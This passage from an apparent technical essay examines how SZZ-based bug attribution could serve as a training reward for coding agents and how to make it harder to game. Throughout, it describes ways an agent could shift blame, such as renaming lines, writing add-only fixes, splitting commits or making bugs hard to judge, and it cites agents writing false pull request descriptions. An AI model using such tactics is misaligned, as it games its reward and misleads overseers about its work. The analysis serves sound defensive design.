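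Messages can be inaccurate without intent to deceive. *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a manual check of about 108 commits, in which accurate messages were rare except for trivial changes. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), a review of earlier research, found that many messages lack the detail that tools need to recognise bug fixes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions of their own pull requests can contain false statements. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) gives the example of a message that announces a bug fix when the fix is incomplete.

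The word "refactor" in a message is also weak evidence. The *SemaDiff* paper (2026), which describes a tool that generates tests to detect changes in behaviour, labelled 183 commits that contained a refactoring. It had already excluded commits whose messages mentioned a bug fix, yet 88 of the 183 changed what the program did. The commits were chosen to be difficult, so the share among ordinary refactorings is probably lower.

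Deleting the messages would remove only some of the author's influence, because the investigator would still read code comments and function names that the same author may have written.

### Checking SZZ's answer with a judge

A cheaper approach keeps SZZ and has a language model check whether its attributions make sense. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to build Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of pull request pairs in which the second fixes a bug that the first introduced. A coding agent must complete the first task without causing that bug. On average, eleven models completed the task 60.7% of the time, but they both completed it and avoided the bug only 14.8% of the time.

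Developers had named the earlier pull request in some pairs, but for more than 90% of pairs Patel and colleagues used SZZ and chose the pull request that accounted for the most lines changed by the fix. They then gave a language model both pull requests, the lines SZZ had traced and a list of the commits in between, and the model returned one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example with total() |
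|---|---|---|
| Authored | The earlier pull request wrote the faulty logic | Agent A writes range(n + 1) |
| Stale origin | The lines were correct until a later change made them wrong | Agent A writes range(n), and a later commit makes callers pass the last index instead of the number of prices |
| Carried | The earlier pull request only moved or reshaped the lines | Author B renames n |
| Unclear | The evidence doesn't settle the question | The judge sees too little of the change |

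Only "authored" confirms SZZ's answer. To choose "stale origin", the judge has to name the later commit that caused the bug or show that the faulty logic was older than the pull request. But its instructions limit it to scanning the subject lines of the commits in between, so a misleading subject could hide the responsible commit and leave the blame where SZZ put it.

Patel and colleagues started with 11,609 pairs and finished with 212. They removed pairs for many reasons besides SZZ errors, so the drop does not measure SZZ's error rate.

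| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Any possible pair | 11,609 |
| A real and foreseeable bug, a credible culprit, tests in both pull requests, and dates from 2021 to 2026 | 2,262 |
| Code that builds, and tests that pass and fail where expected | 815 |
| A clear task description that doesn't reveal the bug | 492 |
| Inclusion in the final sample | 212 |

The paper measured SZZ's errors separately, on 376 fixes for which maintainers had named the earlier pull request. SZZ gave no answer for 114 of them. Of its 262 answers, 90 were wrong (34.4%). Two language models acting as judges then rejected 77 of the 90 wrong answers and 18 of the 172 right ones. Of the 167 answers left, 13 were wrong (7.8%, although the paper also prints 7.3%).

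Judging SZZ's answers raised precision from 66% to 92%, but lowered the share of all 376 fixes with a correct answer from 46% to 41%. This kind of judge can reject SZZ's answer but doesn't replace it with a better one. It would protect many authors from wrongful penalties but miss slightly more of those who did introduce bugs.

### Running the test on the parent too

A test can check directly whether a commit contained the bug. For total(), a maintainer might add this one along with the fix:

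```
def test_total():
    assert total([3, 4], 2) == 7
```

The test passes at c3, the fix. If author B renamed n in c2, the test fails at c2 because the loop still reads one price too many. This failure shows that the bug was present at c2, but not whether c2 introduced it. Determining that requires running the test on c2's parent as well. The test fails there in the same way, so the bug is older than c2.

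Foresight-SWE includes only half of this check. Patel and colleagues required the second pull request's test to fail on the code just after the first pull request, but the conditions they list do not require the test to pass on the code before that pull request. A pull request that left an older bug in place could meet these conditions, so the benchmark still depends on the judge. A co-author who had not helped to build it reviewed a 10% sample and found that the second pull request fixed a bug from the first in 90.9% of the pairs.

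A full check compares both results:

| Test on the parent | Test on the commit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The commit made the failure appear |
| Fails in the same way | Fails | The bug is older |
| Can't run because the feature doesn't exist yet | Fails | The commit probably added the feature with the bug in it |
| Can't run for another reason | Fails | None |

Bisection, as in git bisect, finds the commit to check. Each test halves the remaining history, so searching 1,000 commits takes about ten tests. Renamed variables, moved functions and fixes that only add lines don't affect the result as long as the test still runs.

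Bisection assumes that the test's result changes only once. If one commit fixed the bug and a later one brought it back, bisection can find either of the two commits that broke the program.

Tests don't settle which commit is responsible for a latent bug. When Kondo and colleagues tested their four latent bugs, each test passed before a later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. This shows that the later commit triggered the failure, but the faulty code was older.

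The choice of test can therefore change who gets blamed. In the earlier example where the first caller adds a zero to the list, a direct test of total() traces the bug to agent A, while a test of the whole program traces it to author B. An agent that fixes its own bug and writes the regression test can choose which of these tests to use.

### Old code that won't run

Bisection needs a test, and a fix may not include one. A tool such as *SemaDiff* can generate tests, but a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a bug, so someone still has to decide which behaviour was correct.

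The test also has to run on code that may be years old. Projects change their dependencies and build tools over time, so Patel and colleagues had a language model work out the installation commands separately for each of the four versions needed per pair. Even so, only 815 of 2,262 pairs passed the build and test stage. Some of the rest built correctly, but their tests didn't pass and fail where required. Lyu and colleagues left git bisect out of AgentSZZ because it requires compiling and running the code.

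A new test can fail on old code for reasons unrelated to the bug. Suppose author B renamed n to size in c2 and the maintainer's test calls total([3, 4], size=2). At c1 the parameter is still called n, so the call crashes whether or not the loop is correct. A tool that counts every crash as the bug would look too far back for the commit that introduced it. To avoid this, the tool has to check that the error matches the one in the bug report and skip versions where the test can't run. If those versions surround the commit that introduced the bug, bisection can only narrow the search to a range of commits.

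An agent could search the history for a few likely culprits, and a test could then check each one and its parent, so fewer old versions would need to run. Lyu and colleagues suggest running code in this way to separate commits that introduce a bug from those that only expose it. The approach fails if the agent leaves the real culprit off its list, but if the test already fails on every parent, the bug is older than all the commits on the list.

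Even a successful test identifies only the commit or pull request that caused a failure, not which of its lines did. The median first pull request in Foresight-SWE changed 99 lines, and the largest changed 10,833.

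## How can a defect-based reward be made harder to game?

An attribution rule is hard to game if it assigns a bug to the same author no matter how people arrange their commits, provided the program's behavior doesn't change. A company can test this before training an agent on the rule. No published study seems to have done so for coding agents, so the test and calculations below are proposals and worked examples unless a source is named.

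### An invariance test for attribution rules

The test compares the rule's answers on several versions of one history:

1. Take a history in which the bug-introducing commit is known, and record which authors the rule charges.
2. Copy the history and make one rearrangement, such as a rename on the faulty line, a commit split in two, or an unrelated edit added to the fix.
3. Run the program to check that the bug still appears before the fix and disappears after it.
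4. Run the rule on the copy and compare the authors it charges with those in step 1.
5. Repeat this for many bugs, and count how often each rearrangement moves the charge.

*SZZBench* could supply the histories, because it builds each repository from a text file that researchers can edit.

The next table applies the test to total(), where agent A wrote the faulty loop in c1. The first rule is R-SZZ without a date filter, which assigns the bug to the author of the latest candidate commit. The second runs the maintainer's regression test on older versions to find where the failure began.

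| Rearrangement | Who can make it | R-SZZ charges | Regression test charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | A | A |
| c2 also renames n | Author B | B | A |
| Two commits create total() instead of one | Agent A | A | A |
| The fix also rewrites C's older log messages | Whoever writes the fix | A | A |
| The fix also rewrites a log message from c2 | Whoever writes the fix | B | A |
| The fix comes in two stages | Whoever writes the fix | A and the maintainer | A |
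| The fix only adds "n = n - 1" | Whoever writes the fix | Nobody | A |

The blame assigned by R-SZZ shifts in four of the six rearrangements, and whoever writes the fix controls three of those four. The blame assigned by the regression test never shifts, but that depends on how the maintainer writes the test, since a test that uses a parameter's new name can't run on versions from before the rename.

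The worst result matters more than the average because an agent that writes its own fixes can choose the add-only version every time and escape blame, even if the rule handles the other five rearrangements perfectly. A small test can also miss problems. If a rearrangement shifts the blame for none of the 50 bugs tested, it could still do so for about 6% of bugs in general.

A company would also need to measure accuracy, because a rule that never blames anyone passes the invariance test perfectly. It would need to repeat the test during training, too. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes leaks already in the training environment from shortcuts that depend on how the agent behaves. A fixed list of rearrangements covers only the ones people thought of, so later tests should add commit patterns from the agent's own recent work.

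### Charging the task instead of the commit

If the company counts each bug against the whole pull request, an agent can't shift blame between commits inside it. Counting bugs against the task also stops an agent from shifting blame between pull requests when it spreads one task over several. The company knows which agent it gave each task to, so a false author name in Git doesn't shift the blame either.

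This would correct only one of R-SZZ's four errors in the table. The tool could group both stages of the fix into one task and stop treating the first stage as a candidate. But it would also exclude a first fix that introduced a new bug, as in the Apache Pig case. Author B's rename belongs to a different task from agent A's loop, so it still shifts the blame. The label also becomes less precise, because it covers all the code in the task.

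Mozilla already has people attribute bugs to tasks. In April 2019 it added a "regressed by" field to its bug tracker, where people name the earlier issue whose fix introduced the bug. According to *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests*, 608 people had helped to link 9,110 issues by the time of the study. The developers assigned to either issue check the link. People can link two issues even if the bug's fix only adds lines or shares no file with the change that introduced the bug. If the link carried a penalty, though, the developer facing it could be one of the people checking the link.

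### Sharing the penalty

Dividing a bug's penalty among several authors who may have contributed to it can leave each of them with too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a bug carries a penalty of 5 points, and either A or B could prevent it with extra checks that would reduce the checker's other rewards by 3 points. If A alone would receive the penalty, checking leaves A 2 points better off. If A and B would split the penalty evenly, whoever checks gives up 3 points to avoid losing 2.5, so neither has a reason to check.

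*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed this problem for teams of workers, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. Suppose an employer sees only the team's total output. If output falls, the employer can't tell who worked less, so it has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them from working less. For a small loss in a team of n people, the cuts must add up to about n times the loss. But if the team always shares out exactly what it produces, total pay falls only by the loss itself, so no such sharing rule can produce the best level of effort.

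The problem goes away if the employer doesn't have to pay out everything. It can promise each worker a fixed sum if the team reaches its target and nothing if it doesn't. A company that trains agents has more freedom, because penalties in training are only numbers. It can deduct 5 points from both A and B for the same bug. Both then have a reason to prevent it, and neither gains by shifting the blame to the other.

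This works only if the company penalizes the right people. If it penalizes everyone who edited the function, author B loses reward for renaming a parameter and learns to leave old code alone. Penalizing every agent on a project for all of its bugs also makes the signal noisier. With ten similar agents, nine-tenths of the bugs behind each agent's penalty come from the others. An agent would need to make about ten times as many changes before its own improvement became detectable.

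More careful ways to divide blame have limits too. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied groups of agents that share a goal and fall short of the best possible result. They proved that no rule can always meet all four of these conditions:

- The charges add up to the whole loss.
- Agents that contributed equally pay equally.
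- An agent that contributed nothing pays nothing.
- An agent never pays more for a choice that leaves the group at least as well off, if the others' behaviour stays the same.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, assigns each agent the average effect of correcting it, taken over every order in which the agents could be corrected one at a time. It meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. It meets the last three conditions, but the total blame can exceed the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a compromise called average participation, which keeps the total blame from exceeding the loss and meets a weaker form of the fourth condition.

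For a 5-point loss with two causes, their formulas give these charges:

| Rule | Either author could have prevented it alone | Only both together could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.5 each | 2.5 each |
| Marginal contribution | 5 each | 0 each |
| Average participation | 2.5 each | 0.83 each |

The coupon and store credit bug fits the first column, because capping the deduction in either commit would have prevented the negative payment. Two separate faults that each crash the same order fit the second column. Under marginal contribution, both authors have a full incentive to act in the first case, and neither has any in the second.

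These formulas require information about what would have happened if each author had written correct code, which SZZ doesn't provide. To get it, someone would have to build and run four versions of the program for two causes, and 1,024 for ten.

Some evidence suggests that a shared reward can change how people write code. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 84 students in 14 teams. The experiment rewarded whole teams, partly because squash merges can change who appears as the author and several people may contribute to a repair that one person commits. Eight teams could earn bonus points for improving their results on automated security scans, and six for improving general code quality. The median number of security issues per line was 0.05 in the first group and 0.08 in the second (p = 0.034).

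That doesn't necessarily mean the code was safer. The same scanners determined the bonus and measured the result, and some of their findings had nothing to do with security. The teams with the security bonus also wrote more code, and adding clean lines lowers the number of issues per line without fixing anything.

### Withholding the penalty when evidence is weak

A company can avoid many wrongful penalties by penalizing developers only when the evidence is clear. For example, it could have a language model check each SZZ attribution, as Patel and colleagues did for their benchmark, and penalize nobody when the model rejects the attribution.

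An agent can respond by making its bugs harder to judge. Suppose the evidence is clear for 60% of an agent's bugs, and the company doesn't penalize the rest. With one bug in every ten changes and a penalty of 5 per penalized bug, the agent loses an average of 0.30 per change. If it adopts commit habits that leave clear evidence for only 20% of its bugs, it loses an average of 0.10 per change while causing just as many bugs.

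Raising the penalty to compensate for the withheld cases could make this worse. Suppose those habits reduce the agent's other rewards by 0.30 per change, perhaps because reviewers reject more of its work.

| Penalty per charged bug | Saving from making cases unclear | Cost of doing so | Worthwhile for the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | No |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |

Economists have found the same effect in models of crime. Stanley (1995) describes a 1990 analysis by Malik in which the largest possible fine may not be best, because higher fines encourage offenders to conceal their crimes. Stanley proposes punishing concealment too where it is easy to detect. Concealment would rarely be easy to detect in code, since a rename that hides a bug looks like one that makes the code clearer.

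Triantafyllou and colleagues define a strict version of withholding, Blackstone consistency, under which an agent must never receive more blame than it would if the facts were fully known. To guarantee this, they consider every account of the agents' behaviour that fits the evidence and assign each agent the least blame that any of those accounts implies. In their simulations, the total blame assigned fell as uncertainty grew, so an agent that can create uncertainty would benefit from such a rule.

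Research on courts doesn't settle how strong the evidence should be. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, describes a trade-off between deterring harmful acts and discouraging legitimate ones. Mungan (2018), in *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof*, finds that when criminals can pay to avoid detection, courts should require less than the usual "more likely than not". Mungan (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion for a model in which innocent people also spend money to avoid being audited. Similarly, a careless coding agent could obscure its bugs, and a careful one could refuse to edit old code. The right threshold therefore depends on how common and how harmful each response is, which the company would have to measure.

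Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that penalties are a poor way to discourage people from hiding evidence, because they also give people a reason to conceal that they hid it. He recommends designing the investigation so that hiding evidence is less worthwhile. For a code repository, the obvious place to start is the bug-fixing commit, since SZZ takes its evidence from it.

### Using fixes that someone else wrote

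If the judged agent doesn't write the fix, it can't choose an add-only repair, mix in unrelated edits or word the commit message so that SZZ misses the fix. It also can't substitute a temporary recovery for a lasting repair, which *Incident-Arena* (2026) counts as an exploit when an agent does it deliberately to pass the checks. A temporary recovery such as a restart may leave no code change for SZZ to trace.

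The simplest version ignores any fix by the agent that wrote the bug. This discards a lot of evidence, because in the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent product opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests. Ignoring those fixes would reduce the earlier model's penalty from 0.345 per change to about 0.105. An agent could reduce it to 0.035 by fixing 90% of its own bugs before anyone else did. Users would benefit from the quick fixes, but the agent would have little reason to avoid causing the bugs.

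A better version separates the repair that users receive from the one used for attribution. Agent A could ship a fix that adds "n = n - 1", while another developer corrects the loop in a copy that never ships. SZZ would then trace the second fix to c1. This requires one extra repair for each bug that an agent fixes itself. The other developer should be a person or a different model, because another copy of the same agent may write fixes in the same way.

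An independent fixer can't solve every problem in the table. Author B's rename still shifts the blame, and many bugs are missing checks, which any fixer would repair by adding lines. In the Linux kernel, 17.5% of fixes deleted no lines.

### Auditing a random sample

Investigating every bug with tests and human review would be expensive, but a company could investigate one in ten, chosen at random, and use the results to correct the penalties based on SZZ. For each investigated bug, it would subtract the author's SZZ-based penalty from the penalty the author should have received, multiply the difference by ten, and add the result to the author's total penalty.

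Suppose SZZ assigns agent A's 5-point penalty to author B. One time in ten, an audit deducts 50 points from A and gives 50 to B. A therefore still loses 5 points on average, while B loses 5 each time but gets them back on average through the audits. Shifting the blame doesn't reduce A's average penalty unless A can also mislead the auditor.

This makes the reward noisier. The next table shows how many changes a company would need, both before and after an agent halved its bug rate, for the difference to reach two standard errors. It assumes one bug in ten changes before the improvement, SZZ recall of 0.69, perfect audits and no wrongful charges.

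| Method | Changes needed before and after, each | Average saving from moving one bug's blame |
|---|---|---|
| SZZ alone | 330 | 5 points |
| Audits of one bug in ten, without SZZ | 2,400 | None |
| SZZ corrected by those audits | 890 | None |

The combined method would need only about 13 audits for those 1,780 changes. But it depends on occasional very large penalties, which could make training unstable. If the company capped each correction at 10 points, agent A would lose an average of only 1 point for a bug whose blame had moved, so it would again benefit from shifting blame.

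Audits can also fail, because an investigator may believe a false commit message or be unable to run old code. The agent also mustn't be able to predict which bugs the company will audit. A sample of fixed bugs leaves out those that nobody has found, so the company could audit random changes instead. If one change in ten contains a bug, finding each bug takes ten reviews on average, even if the reviewers miss none.

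### Keeping attribution out of the reward

A company could use attribution only to monitor its agents and study where bugs come from. Training would then create no direct pressure to shift blame. Random errors would do less harm because researchers would look at totals over thousands of changes. They could also correct those totals with audits, without giving any agent a 50-point penalty.

The company would lose a training signal about bugs that appear after an agent has finished its task, which current agents are poor at avoiding. The models that Patel and colleagues tested both completed the task and avoided the later bug in 6% to 25% of cases. Given a description of the bug, five of the models fixed it 91% of the time on average. The difficulty is therefore noticing these bugs, and training on later bugs might help with that.

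Instructions can recover part of that loss. When Patel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review its own finished work, it completed the task and avoided the bug in 36% of cases, up from 25%. But it completed the task, with or without the bug, in 68% of cases, down from 78%.

Another option is to turn old bugs into new training tasks. Foresight-SWE, the benchmark from Patel and colleagues, scores agents with hidden tests taken from the later fix, and a company could use similar tests as a reward. The median gap between the earlier pull request and its fix is 88 days, but an agent in training would get its result at the end of the attempt. The tests check what the code does, so renaming a variable or splitting a commit wouldn't help the agent. SZZ would only help find suitable tasks, so a wrong attribution would produce a poor task but wouldn't penalise an innocent author.

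This approach covers fewer bugs than a penalty on all later defects, because someone must already have found and fixed the bug, and the old code must still run. The Foresight-SWE score also doesn't penalise unnecessary defensive code, so an agent trained on it might add checks everywhere.

For now, hidden tests are a better basis for the reward than SZZ, because they remove the easiest ways to shift blame and agents still learn about later bugs from them. The company would also have to avoid using raw blame counts to decide which agents to keep, or it would still be selecting agents whose bugs are hard to trace.
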